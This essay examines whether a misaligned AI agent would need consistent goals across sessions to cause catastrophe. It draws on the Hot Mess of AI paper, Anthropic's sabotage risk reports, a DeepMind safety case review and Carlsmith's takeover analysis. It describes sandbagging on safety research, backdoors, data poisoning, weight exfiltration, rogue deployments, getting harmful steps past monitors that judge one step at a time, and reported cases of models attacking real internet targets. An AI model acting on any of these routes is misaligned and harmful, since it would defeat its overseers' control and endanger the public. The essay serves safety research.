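An agent that fails two-thirds of its long tasks might fail the same way each time or a different way each time. Identical failures suggest that something, perhaps an unintended goal, keeps steering the agent to the wrong result. Failures that vary between runs look more like incoherence. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran language models many times on the same tasks to measure how much of their error came from this variation. They were testing a 2023 hypothesis by Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's five authors. They concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex work, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal.

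If the result is right, a single-minded maximiser is less likely. How much the result matters to the local-coherence argument depends on what was measured.

### Splitting an error in two

Suppose a model answers one multiple-choice question many times. Write each answer as a list f, with a 1 for the option the model picked and a 0 for every other option, and write the correct answer y the same way. The squared error of an answer, ‖y − f‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, so it is 0 for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one. Now let f̄ be the average of all the model's answers, and split the difference:

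y − f = (y − f̄) + (f̄ − f)

Squaring this and averaging over the runs gives ‖y − f̄‖², plus the average of ‖f̄ − f‖², plus a cross term that is twice the product of (y − f̄) and the average of (f̄ − f). But the average of (f̄ − f) is zero, because f̄ is the average of f. The cross term vanishes, leaving

average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f̄ − f‖²

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much single answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, after adding up both over all the questions:

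error-incoherence = sum of variances / sum of errors

A model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 0. Hägele and colleagues compare failures dominated by bias to classic misalignment, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

Statisticians usually apply this split to a model they retrain many times. In these experiments the weights stay fixed, and most of the variation comes from the random choice of words and, in the multiple-choice tests, from the sample questions in the prompt. The measure therefore compares separate sessions of one model.

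For most of the multiple-choice results, the team defined the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This error splits in a similar way:

average of −log f(correct) = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and f̄ is a geometric mean of the runs' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The trends were similar under both definitions.

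### What the team measured

The work dates from the summer of 2025. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All are well behind current models.

The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a general knowledge test from which the team used 5,700 questions. Each model answered each question at least 30 times, usually three times with each of ten sets of sample questions. Claude and the OpenAI models gave a probability for every option, so their answers could reflect uncertainty instead of a guess. The team then sorted the questions into groups by the average length of the model's reasoning. The longer the reasoning for a group, the larger the share of the error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family the pattern was almost identical at every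 size, although the larger models made fewer mistakes.

For software, the team used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Agents attempted each problem 30 times in a bare command-line environment, with up to 250 messages and an hour per attempt. The team recorded which of the problem's automatic tests the agent's code passed and compared that record with one in which every test passed. Errors again varied more on problems where agents took more actions. This variation rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started lowest, and less steeply for o4-mini, which started higher.

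The safety questions were about the models themselves, for instance whether they would accept changes to their training objective. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every run, though the team chose this example because it was among the most variable. For the open-ended questions, which had no correct answer from which to measure bias, the team used an OpenAI program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measured how much the lists varied. They usually varied more when the reasoning was longer. These results are weaker evidence than the software results because such lists also differ when only the wording does, the team's multiple-choice plots leave out question sets without a noticeable trend, and what a model writes about disconnection may not match what it would do.

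In the last experiment, the team trained small models from scratch to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that improves a result step by step. The optimiser was looking for the lowest point, b, of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions:

g(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

The matrix A made the bowl's curvature fifty times greater in one direction than in another, which makes the descent harder. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million weights and learned from 20,000 sample descents. Each model then generated its own descents from 4,096 starting points, for 2,048 steps. The longer a descent went on, the more of the error came from variance. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The team inferred that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably, which is reassuring for anyone worried about competent agents with wrong goals.

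But these models always chose the likeliest next digit, so two runs from the same starting point would have been identical, and the variance came from the different starting points. The experiment is closer to a test of whether an agent ends up in the same place from different contexts than to one of repeated runs.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small models' bias came from inability. A model that cannot follow the path ends up in the wrong place, but this doesn't show that it prefers the wrong place. A co-author of the Hot Mess paper replied that inability could be a cause of a tendency. That fits the meaning of "tendency", but then bias need not indicate misalignment, and that link is what makes the measurement interesting. The same problem affects the exam questions, since a model with a common misconception about chemistry will give the same wrong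 answer thirty times without having a goal. A commenter defended the experiment more narrowly, as some evidence that models learn the right target first. It may be evidence of this, but only for models whose trainers supplied the right target.

### Why longer runs vary more

Hard questions take more reasoning, so sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. This alone doesn't make the main result trivial, because mistakes can be consistent. A hard question with one tempting wrong answer, for example, can produce almost pure bias. One commenter on the critique did think the result was trivial, arguing that people and monkeys also make more mistakes on harder tasks, so mistakes must make up a growing share of the error unless deliberate misbehaviour increases just as much.

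To separate length from difficulty, the team compared runs on the same question, splitting each model's answers at the median reasoning length for that question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but was correct about as often. Splitting attempts at the same programming problem by number of actions gave a similar result.

This answers the simplest version of the objection but leaves another explanation open. On some questions, a short argument may support only option B, while a longer one can make a case for A, C or D. Longer answers to such a question would vary more no matter who wrote them, so the variation would mostly reflect the question rather than the model.

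Making a model think longer is a better test of whether length causes error-incoherence, and the team did this too. OpenAI and Anthropic let users set how much reasoning a model may do before it answers. Larger allowances improved accuracy, and they slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length caused error-incoherence, larger allowances should have raised it. An unusually long run probably often means the model is having difficulty. The team suspects that larger allowances help because they leave room to correct mistakes, but counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning gave no clear signal. So the link between length and error-incoherence gives little reason to expect that an agent will become erratic on a long sequence of steps it finds easy.

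Averaging also reduces variance. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias did not change. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging ten answers removes 45% of the error and reduces error-incoherence from 50% to about 9%. An agent can't average its actions this way, because it usually can't undo the first one before trying the second. A company could still ask ten sessions whether a command looks safe before letting an eleventh run it, which would help most against failures this measure counts as variance.

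### Larger models and cleverer creatures

Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis was about intelligence, and the evidence for it is mixed. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model had reasoned about them. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. In the same test on two other model families, error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

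The abstract reports that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". The critique calls this selective because error-incoherence fell with size for Gemma 3 in four of five groups of questions. Its author first wrote that coherence improved with size in almost every experiment, but softened this after a commenter objected. One of the paper's authors replied that the relationship with size is complex and the relationship with length is extremely robust, which seems a fair description of the data.

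Arithmetic may account for part of the rise on hard questions. Suppose an agent's code passes a single software test in a fraction p of runs. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is exactly p. If an agent that always failed the test now passes half the time, its error-incoherence has risen from 0 to 50% only because it passes more often. For a single test, then, the relative share of variance does not separate the type of error from its rate, although Hägele and colleagues write in their blog post that it does. Over many tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are distributed. Agents generally did worse on long problems, which by itself would have lowered error-incoherence, but it rose, so the arithmetic supports the team's finding on length.

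The paper also reprints Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey. Four people drew up a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

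There were only eleven rankings, and although the raters largely agreed about intelligence, they disagreed widely about coherence. The wording of the question may explain this, because raters had to judge both how well a single goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* observed that an entity can be coherent in one of these senses but not the other. A thermostat looks more coherent than Google by the first measure, while a clever person can pursue many unrelated projects skilfully without undermining any of them. The raters were also judging global coherence, the coherence of each entity's behaviour as a whole. Someone with a dozen half-related projects would rank low but might still be formidable at whichever one they were working on.

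### Six ends and one password

Suppose a company runs an agent 100 times on the same task. Ten runs go as intended. The other 90 pursue six different unwanted ends, with 15 runs each. Counting these as seven possible outcomes, the average list f̄ has 0.10 for the intended outcome and 0.15 for each of the others. The squared-error version then gives

bias² = (1 − 0.10)² + 6 × 0.15² = 0.945

error = 0.90 × 2 = 1.8

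variance = 1.8 − 0.945 = 0.855

and error-incoherence is 0.855 / 1.8, or 47.5%. Now suppose that the agent needs an administrator's password for every one of the six ends, and steals it in all 90 runs. If the company records what the agent took and ignores what it wanted the password for, there are only two outcomes, and the figure drops to 10%.

| How the company sorts the 90 bad runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
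|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different end in every run | 0.819 | 0.981 | 1.8 | 54.5% |
| Six ends, 15 runs each | 0.945 | 0.855 | 1.8 | 47.5% |
| One outcome: the agent stole the password | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 10% |

The agent did the same things in the last two rows. Sorting the sessions by their ends is useful for judging whether they would help each other, but someone who guards the passwords would do better to sort them by means, and would find the agent's misconduct very predictable. Instrumental convergence predicts this combination of varied ends and shared means, so a high figure for ends is not evidence against it.

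The software experiment recorded neither. It compared which tests the finished code passed, so an agent that fixed a bug and one that tampered with the program to pass the same tests would count as having done the same thing.

The figures also depend on the choice of formula. With the logarithmic error, and the tiny probability that the team substitutes for zero to keep the logarithms finite, the six-ends row comes out at about 87% and the password row at about 11%. The team found that trends can survive a change of formula, but whether a particular figure is above or below one half means little.

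The share of error that comes from variance also doesn't show how much error there is. In the critique's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" but hardly ever wrong. The critique's question is why that should reassure anyone about the model's goals. One of the paper's authors replied that this would be a much better situation, because any unwanted goal would then not be consistent across instances or over time.

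The password example shows why that answer fails. When there is only one kind of bad outcome, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so it is 10% if the agent steals the password in 90 runs out of 100 and 99% if it steals it in one. If the hypothetical coding agent copied its weights by chance in one of every 10,000 runs of the same repair, it would score 99.99%, even if it followed the same plan for the same purpose every time. A high figure means that the bad runs differ from what the agent usually does, but they needn't differ from each other, and none of them needs to be muddled.

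If something in the context had caused the theft, rerunning the same storage repair would produce a theft every time, and error-incoherence for that task would instead be 0. Repeated runs can therefore distinguish bad luck from a trigger, which helps a company that wants to find the trigger. But the tester has to pick the right task, because a total over thousands of tasks would hide the thefts among ordinary mistakes. As in the shutdown tests, the number of runs also matters, because thirty runs would include a one-in-10,000 event only about 0.3% of the time. The team found that 30 samples gave stable averages over all questions, and noted that more samples of a single question can reveal rare answers.

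Deliberate deception is an even harder case. The critique argues that the paper assumes away a model that behaves well until it can safely misbehave. An author disagreed, arguing that such a model reliably causes an outcome nobody wants and so should show up as bias. But that bias would appear only if a test gave the model a chance to misbehave that it would take. In tests where the model behaves well, its deception adds nothing to the bias, and its unintentional mistakes can still look like scatter.

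Randomness can also be part of a good plan. A commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to mix moves unpredictably, so an optimal player would look incoherent. A saboteur with ten places to hide a flaw might likewise choose among them at random, so that finding one flaw wouldn't help a reviewer predict where the next would be.

### Steady runs that end in different places

After the critique appeared, one of the authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" was a more exact name for what they had studied. The study did not cover consistency within a single transcript or how few errors a model makes, both of which people also call coherence. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

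The team then revised both the paper and the blog post. The original abstract, which is still on the website of the ICLR conference where *The Hot Mess of AI* appeared, says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised paper makes this claim only about the models' failures, and calls the quantity "error-incoherence". The blog post originally claimed that scale doesn't imply supercoherence, but now makes that claim only about errors. The team also replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with an item on the limits of the framework. In a later reply, they apologised for sloppiness in the post, which they had written much more hastily than the paper, but defended the paper. Its abstract still predicts that AI will occasionally cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

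That prediction assumes that differences between runs reflect disorder within each run. Two agents could each take 200 steps per run and produce the 100 outcomes in the example. The first picks a goal at the first step, more or less at random, and works towards it for the rest of the run. The second keeps switching goals and finishes wherever it is after the last step. Both score 47.5%, although only the second is a hot mess and only the first fits the local-coherence argument.

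A commenter who defended the study doubted that an agent of the first kind could last, because an agent that picks its objective at random and then loses track of what it was doing yesterday may pick a different objective today and make little progress. The objection is reasonable for separate sessions without shared notes. Within one session, though, the agent can see its own earlier steps, and in the goal-drift experiments those steps influenced it too much, if anything.

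The study therefore does little to weaken premise 3 of the argument, that a capable agent can hold an aim for long enough, but it doesn't support the premise either. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small random deviations build up over a run unless something corrects them, and that many real actions are irreversible, which would count against the premise. If that is right, some of the scatter they measured came from agents wavering within runs. But they did not test this mechanism, and agents do correct some of their mistakes.

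They also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence: systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small share of all systems that change over time according to fixed rules. The critique uses an answer from Claude to reply that systems that write grammatical English are equally rare, yet developers have built them. One author agreed and said this was the point, since developers have to work for every such property. The author added that work on reliability over long tasks reduces the total error but does not particularly affect how that error splits into bias and variance. In a dangerous session, the total may matter more than the split, because an agent that makes fewer errors of every kind is also better at finishing something its developer would hate.

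The choice of tasks also limits what these results show. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers, but they expect it to dominate as models get better if developers reward the wrong thing. Their results are therefore no reason to worry less about an agent that has learned in training to pass tests by any available means, and they say this makes research on badly chosen objectives more important.

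The study is more informative about global coherence. If Sonnet 4 had been consistently determined to avoid disconnection, and had no reason to hide it, its answers probably would not have changed with every run.

### Measuring a single session

A tester could tell the two 200-step agents apart by saving a run partway through and resuming many copies from the same point. If the agent has settled on an end by then, the copies will mostly reach it. If it is wandering, they will scatter. For any step t, the total variance splits again:

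variance of outcomes = variance settled by step t + variance still open at step t

The settled part is how much the copies' average outcome varies from one saved run to another, and the open part is how much copies of the same run vary among themselves. For the agent that chooses at once, all 0.855 is settled after the first step, while for an agent that wanders until the last moment, nearly all of it is still open at step 150. Unlike bias, both parts can be measured without knowing the correct answer, so the method would also work for open-ended tasks.

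Copies might still reach the same outcome for reasons unrelated to their goals. If the agent has deleted the only backup by step 50, every copy run from that point will end with a lost backup, whatever it is trying to do. The tester would have to add obstacles, such as a changed password or a full disk, and see whether the copies find other ways to reach the same outcome. They would also have to record the copies' methods and outcomes separately. To tell whether copies can't do the intended task or prefer not to, the tester could give some of them extra help with it. If a copy then does the task properly, the problem was probably inability.

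All of this requires restoring every file and server to its exact state at the moment of the save, which is practical in a sealed test environment but hardly possible on the open internet. Anthropic did part of this when it re-ran portions of the security-test sessions with altered clues. Re-running sessions with obstacles instead of altered clues would show how hard it is to divert an agent once it has started.

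## Which disasters need one session and which need a long campaign

An agent that nobody can divert still does only as much harm as fits into the time it has. Premise 2 of the local-coherence argument says that some catastrophic sequences fit within one session or one deployment. Whether they do depends on the harm, and there are roughly three kinds:

- A single irreversible act does its damage at once, or sets off damage that nobody can stop. Releasing a dangerous pathogen is the plainest example.
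- An opening act does little harm by itself and matters only if much else follows. Exfiltration is one.
- An accumulation is a large number of small acts that do serious harm only if most of them push the same way, as when a model steadily withholds effort from safety research.

One session in which an AI pursues a goal is enough for a disaster that takes a single irreversible act. One session is also enough to start a disaster that takes several steps, but someone or something then has to carry out the rest. Harm that builds up gradually takes many sessions that push in the same direction, so inconsistency between sessions protects people from it.

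### The eight pathways

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes eight pathways by which the model could contribute to a catastrophe. It rates each for frequency (how often the model would have to take misaligned actions) and complexity (how difficult the hardest of those actions would be). The table gives Anthropic's ratings, and the last column classifies the pathways by the three kinds of harm, which Anthropic does not use.

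| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding effort across safety research | High | Low | Accumulation |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Opening act |
| Planting backdoors in code for later misaligned models | Low | High | Opening act |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Accumulation |
| Exfiltration and independent operation | Low | High | Opening act |
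| Persistent rogue deployment inside the company | Moderate | High | Opening act |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Any of the three |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Accumulation |

None of the eight is clearly a single irreversible act. This is because Anthropic's definition of sabotage covers acts that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. It is not evidence that an AI couldn't carry out a single irreversible act.

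Disasters differ in who has to carry them forward after a model's first harmful act. Suppose a model tampers with the experiment that decides whether a monitoring method works, so that a useless method looks good. After the session ends, the company's own researchers carry the harm forward by relying on the result, and no later session has to share the model's aim. The tampering itself is the hard part, because Anthropic tries not to rely heavily on any one experiment and checks findings more thoroughly as it comes to depend on them. The model would have to find a result that matters and reverse it without raising suspicion. Anthropic also expects it could undo most of this harm if it noticed fairly quickly.

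A backdoor relies on a later model to exploit it, so the flaw must be easy for that model to find but hard for engineers to find. According to the report, a later model that finds the flaw only because it is far more capable than the engineers probably didn't need the backdoor. Creating a useful backdoor therefore takes careful strategy or many attempts.

After an exfiltration or the start of a rogue deployment, the agent itself has to carry out the remaining steps toward catastrophic harm. In a rogue deployment, a copy of the model runs unmonitored on the company's own systems with weakened safeguards. Anthropic counts a rogue deployment as persistent only if it lasts more than a few days, and treats shorter ones as targeted sabotage.

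### Small acts that add up

Withholding effort is the easiest of the eight to do once, but among the hardest to do well enough to matter. A model needs no cunning to write a buggy script, pursue a poor idea or take too long over an experiment. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to do this very often without performing so much worse than on other work that somebody investigates. When Anthropic wrote its report in February 2026, people still took part in every critical piece of safety research. The company thought that selectively withholding effort was unlikely to make a given experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long.

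An agent that is equally careless in all its work slows safety research and everything else alike. The danger comes when it slows safety research more than other work, or when its errors tend to mislead researchers in the same direction. Suppose that each of 10,000 sessions tilts a research programme's conclusions by one unit, towards either overrating or underrating a model's safety. If the directions are random, the total is typically within about 100 units of zero. If 51% of the sessions tilt towards overrating, the expected total is 200 units in that direction, and at 60% it is 2,000.

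So a slight shared bias can outweigh a lot of random variation, even though such a bias is much less than a goal. Zvi expects a company to catch conscious sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) over time, but not necessarily underperformance from a lack of motivation. He thinks the latter already exists to some extent, but doubts that it is large enough to be a serious problem yet.

Harm that builds up over many sessions doesn't require global coherence either. A model that slacked in every safety-research session and worked hard in all the others would cause it. Inconsistency across contexts therefore offers less protection, because the model only has to be consistent within the relevant kind of work. The evidence on whether Claude slacks in this way is limited. Anthropic sees similar improvement from model to model on safety-related and general tasks, but it isn't confident that it would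 notice selectively poor work in one research area.

Data poisoning needs more bad examples than a model can produce in a single transcript, so Anthropic concludes one session would not be enough. The model would have to supply enough poisoned data to change its successor's behaviour while keeping each example subtle and the number of suspicious examples small. The report mentions a possible shortcut in which the model puts malicious instructions into a widely used internal tool. One session could then set off the poisoning if other sessions followed those instructions.

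Swaying a government is harder because a model would have to choose what to show many officials and advisers, over many conversations, without making any of them suspicious. Anthropic thinks its evidence against consistent dangerous goals is largely enough to rule this out, except where an adversary has planted a hidden behaviour or a harmful aim spreads between sessions.

### Which pathways the evidence covers

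Anthropic's confidence that Opus 4.6 would not attempt a pathway depends largely on how often the model would have to act. The company calls the model's probable lack of inclination a strong mitigating factor for withholding effort, poisoning data and swaying governments, and a moderate one for the other five pathways. It reasons that frequent misbehaviour in unrelated contexts would probably reflect a consistent goal, which tests should catch, while one or two bad acts could come from a context that no test covered. Anthropic also says that some forms of sabotage do not strictly require coherent misaligned goals.

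Anthropic (2025) had already said much the same in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It found the evidence strongly reassuring about pathways to harm that require a model to act very reliably for a long time without being detected, but less reassuring about harm from one-off actions. Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, bad at covering its tracks and unlikely to hold dangerous goals from one interaction to the next. These weaknesses would hinder a long plan but would not reliably prevent a single bad decision, and Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4 might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts.

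One of the nine pathways in the pilot report was a model that leaks proprietary information to damage its developer. A leak takes only one message, which supports the local-coherence argument. That support is limited, because Anthropic considered this pathway the furthest removed from direct catastrophe, though also the hardest to rule out. The Opus 4.6 report dropped it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, dropped the two pathways outside Anthropic and kept the six inside it, because few outside customers had access to the model. It also replaced "sabotage" with "undermining" in the name of the targeted pathway, and it covered misaligned acts that raise the risk of disaster as a side effect. The August report restored the two outside pathways. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*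 (2026), the August report also raised the overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

In its more specific April update, Anthropic thought the main risk from context-dependent misalignment came from pathways that need only rare misaligned actions, if the context that triggers the misbehaviour also happens to offer a good opportunity for harm. It expected such coincidences to be rare but possible.

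That expectation is reasonable if triggers and opportunities are unrelated. But if the trigger is the chance to gain a great deal, as Zvi suggests, the two would often arrive together. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.6 report that its own offices are probably where goals like self-preservation would be most salient to the model, and where a lot of computing power would be easiest to get.

### One change that everybody accepted

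An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case gives more attention to single irreversible acts. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and DeepMind published this one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it combined the stealth of the most skilled humans with a basic awareness of its own situation, and used test results to argue that Gemini fell short. In the review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) disputed that severe harm requires so much stealth.

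Two accidents have been offered as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a change went out through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed to stop it, without anyone having to deceive anyone.

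The Knight Capital loss falls short of the review's definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The CrowdStrike outage meets that definition. An agent with the same access could presumably have caused the outage on purpose in one session, and would not have needed to stay hidden afterwards. Premise 2 therefore looks secure for economic damage on this scale. But people could repair the computers, so the outage is only weak evidence that one session could cause harm from which a society never recovers.

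Barrett and colleagues also outline how a misaligned model might deliberately cause severe harm. It would learn about its surroundings through ordinary work, combine steps that each look harmless, and gain control of some safeguard or privileged system. DeepMind tested the model largely on its own, whereas a company uses it with software that supplies instructions, memory and tools. That software can give the model information it would otherwise have to work out. If monitors judge steps one at a time, the model can get a harmful series past them without exceptional cunning. The reviewers conclude that an agent needs less awareness and less stealth than DeepMind assumed. In their view, only the most severe pathways, such as helping to produce biological weapons, also require sophisticated goal-directedness and the ability to coordinate with outsiders.

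The argument is much more detailed about awareness and stealth than about goals, so this last finding is best read as expert judgement. It is still plausible, because an agent that wants to disrupt a service it already maintains can act entirely within systems it can reach. Any plan that depends on outsiders involves waiting for them, persuading them and changing the plan when they refuse. The route the reviewers describe may also take more than one session, because the model may have to build up its knowledge through memory that lasts between sessions.

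Defenders of the local-coherence argument can cite this finding, but so can critics, because it implies that the worst outcomes require the most persistence. Which side it favors depends largely on what counts as a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reserves the word for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. That death toll is tens of thousands of times the review's threshold of 100 deaths. According to the reviewers, sophisticated goal-directedness becomes necessary somewhere between these two scales.

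A single act that takes little skill could still have very large effects. Chin distinguishes linear paths to harm from non-linear ones, in which small failures interact and make each other worse. In a tightly optimised supply chain, for example, a minor disruption might set off a rapid collapse. Once a cascade like this starts, it continues without any further effort from the agent that started it. But an agent can't easily plan a cascade it can't predict, so cascades are a better reason to worry about accidents than about purposeful harm.

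### What must follow an escape

Suppose the coding agent succeeds in transferring a complete copy of its weights to a rented server. The best reply to the local-coherence argument is that the copy would still have much to do before it could cause a catastrophe. It would need suitable processors and software, which somebody would have to pay for or the copy would have to steal. It would also have to keep itself running while investigators looked for it, and eventually do far more harm than a financial loss. This could take months, so an aim that lasted only one session would not be enough.

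In February 2026, Anthropic thought this work was near or beyond the limits of Opus 4.6. Even if nobody pursued it, the escaped model might well run out of money or shut down because of a technical error. The new copy also might not cooperate. Anthropic had found no consistent goal that would lead the model to seek independence, so it expected that an escape would take a very unusual trigger in the first session, plus something like a jailbreak (a text that gets a model to ignore its training) to make the new copy continue the plan. It rated the potential for catastrophic harm as low compared with most of the other pathways, and suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it.

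METR's assessment of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 also suggests that the agents were better able to start a rogue deployment than to sustain one. *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), which summarizes the results, reports that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust.

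Agents have improved since then, but one with a time horizon of one working week would still complete three months of human work only about once in 8,000 attempts if its chance of failing stayed constant throughout the task, or about once in 25 on the Weibull curve. An escaped agent might do worse because people would be trying to stop it, but it would also work faster than a person and could survive many setbacks.

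By August, Anthropic was treating exfiltration and persistent rogue deployment as the likely routes to irreversible harm from using its models internally, and argued that it would probably catch and contain both. Zvi is unconvinced that the company can reliably stop future escapes, and he sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, would turn out well. His doubt is fair, because the February argument depended heavily on what Opus 4.6 could not do, and each new model weakens it. But his doubt doesn't by itself show that a newer model could survive for months after escaping.

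An escape could also be dangerous even if the model did not persist. Criminals might steal the weights from the rented server, which would probably be less secure than Anthropic's own, and use them for their own aims. Anthropic notes that this risk exists even if the model's attempt at independence fails.

### A campaign without a consistent model

Defenders of the local-coherence argument have a good answer to the point that some disasters take months. A long campaign needs a lasting aim, but the aim doesn't have to show up in everything the model does. One agent could keep running and refer back to its notes, or an escaped agent could start hundreds of copies and give each the same written aim. Neither plan depends on what the same weights do in the company's other 9,999 sessions.

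This answer works because an escaped agent writes its own instructions. Inside the company, staff decide what each session is for, so a harmful aim has to arise again each time. After escaping, the agent can give its sessions a consistent aim even though the underlying model is not consistent. A rogue deployment inside the company can do the same. A model that wants to slow down safety research cannot do this while it stays in ordinary sessions, because its next instructions will come from a researcher who knows nothing about the plan.

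The copies still have to cooperate. If each of 500 copies had an independent 1% chance of refusing and alerting somebody, the chance that none did so would be less than 1%. But copies that read the same text are not independent, and Carlsmith points out that copies of the same weights are highly correlated in their alignment, so perhaps nearly all of them would cooperate, or nearly none. Even willing copies might not share a goal, since each might want power for itself, as clones of a selfish person would. A single long-running agent is coordinated with itself by default, but it has to keep the same goal through months of summaries and notes.

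A long campaign requires much more goal coherence than a single session but much less than global coherence, because only the sessions that take part have to share a goal.

### When one escape endangers everyone

The length of the campaign also depends on the world the AI escapes into. Carlsmith calls an option a dangerous rogue option if it gives an AI a non-trivial chance of succeeding at some kind of rogue behaviour. People are in a vulnerability condition when one or more AIs would have such options unless somebody actively closed them off. Safety then depends on the AIs' motives, those efforts, or both.

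A vulnerability is local if successful rogue behaviour would not seriously risk a full-scale loss of human control. Carlsmith's example is an AI that could manipulate its own training to protect its values but could not escape or take over. A vulnerability is global if a failure of motives and safeguards would have a non-trivial chance of causing a full-scale loss of control.

In these terms, Anthropic was treating an escape by Opus 4.6 as a mostly local danger. A later model could steal its own weights in the same number of steps and create a global danger, because it could do more after escaping or because people had come to rely on AI for their defences. Better measurements of the theft itself would not reveal this change.

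Carlsmith also separates easy power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed if an AI attempts it, from attempts with only a fair chance. An AI that could take over easily can ignore the consequences of failure. It would probably also need less patience, since it would face fewer setbacks. In the extreme case, found in older accounts, the AI has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination. Such an AI might finish in a short burst of activity. A takeover therefore requires less coherence as the AI's lead over everyone else grows.

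Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have such a lead if progress were extremely fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new one. But people would then depend on these weaker AIs, which could collude with the new one, either because they share its goal or because they strike a deal, or could go rogue separately. In one of Carlsmith's cases, a company's leading model goes rogue, people ask another company's model for help, and that one goes rogue too, though neither model helped the other or expected its help.

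In that last case the AIs don't need a common goal, but each would have to keep its own goal long enough to succeed, and both would have to fail people at around the same time. Such a joint failure is more likely if the companies train their models in similar ways. Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid a single dominant AI, but he expects the default path to lead to some kind of global vulnerability.

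Some of the guards may not need long-term aims. Carlsmith notes that many protective tasks, such as looking for backdoors in code or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious, don't seem to require much long-range planning. A company could give these tasks to systems that pursue only their current task. A guard that checks one command and then stops has little time to form a purpose of its own, unlike an escaped agent, which has to keep its purpose for months.

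## How often dangerous sessions would occur, and how often they would be caught

Premise 4 of the local-coherence argument is that good conduct in other sessions does not undo the harm from a bad one. This premise is weakest before the harm is complete, because some of the other sessions may expose the bad one.

### Rare events in a large number of sessions

Suppose one session in a million turns harmful. A company that keeps 10,000 one-hour sessions running around the clock runs about 88 million a year, so it should expect about 88 harmful ones a year. Tests would probably miss the problem. In 10,000 test sessions on the same mix of work, the company would have a 1% chance of seeing even one harmful session. It would need about three million test sessions for a 95% chance.

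Those numbers are invented. The rates that testers have measured come from unusual settings and vary enormously. In late July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, or about one in twelve, a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It was running without its usual safeguards, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The rate in Anthropic's own security tests was much lower. Zvi counts three hacking incidents among 141,006 occasions when a model had unintended internet access, or about one in 47,000.

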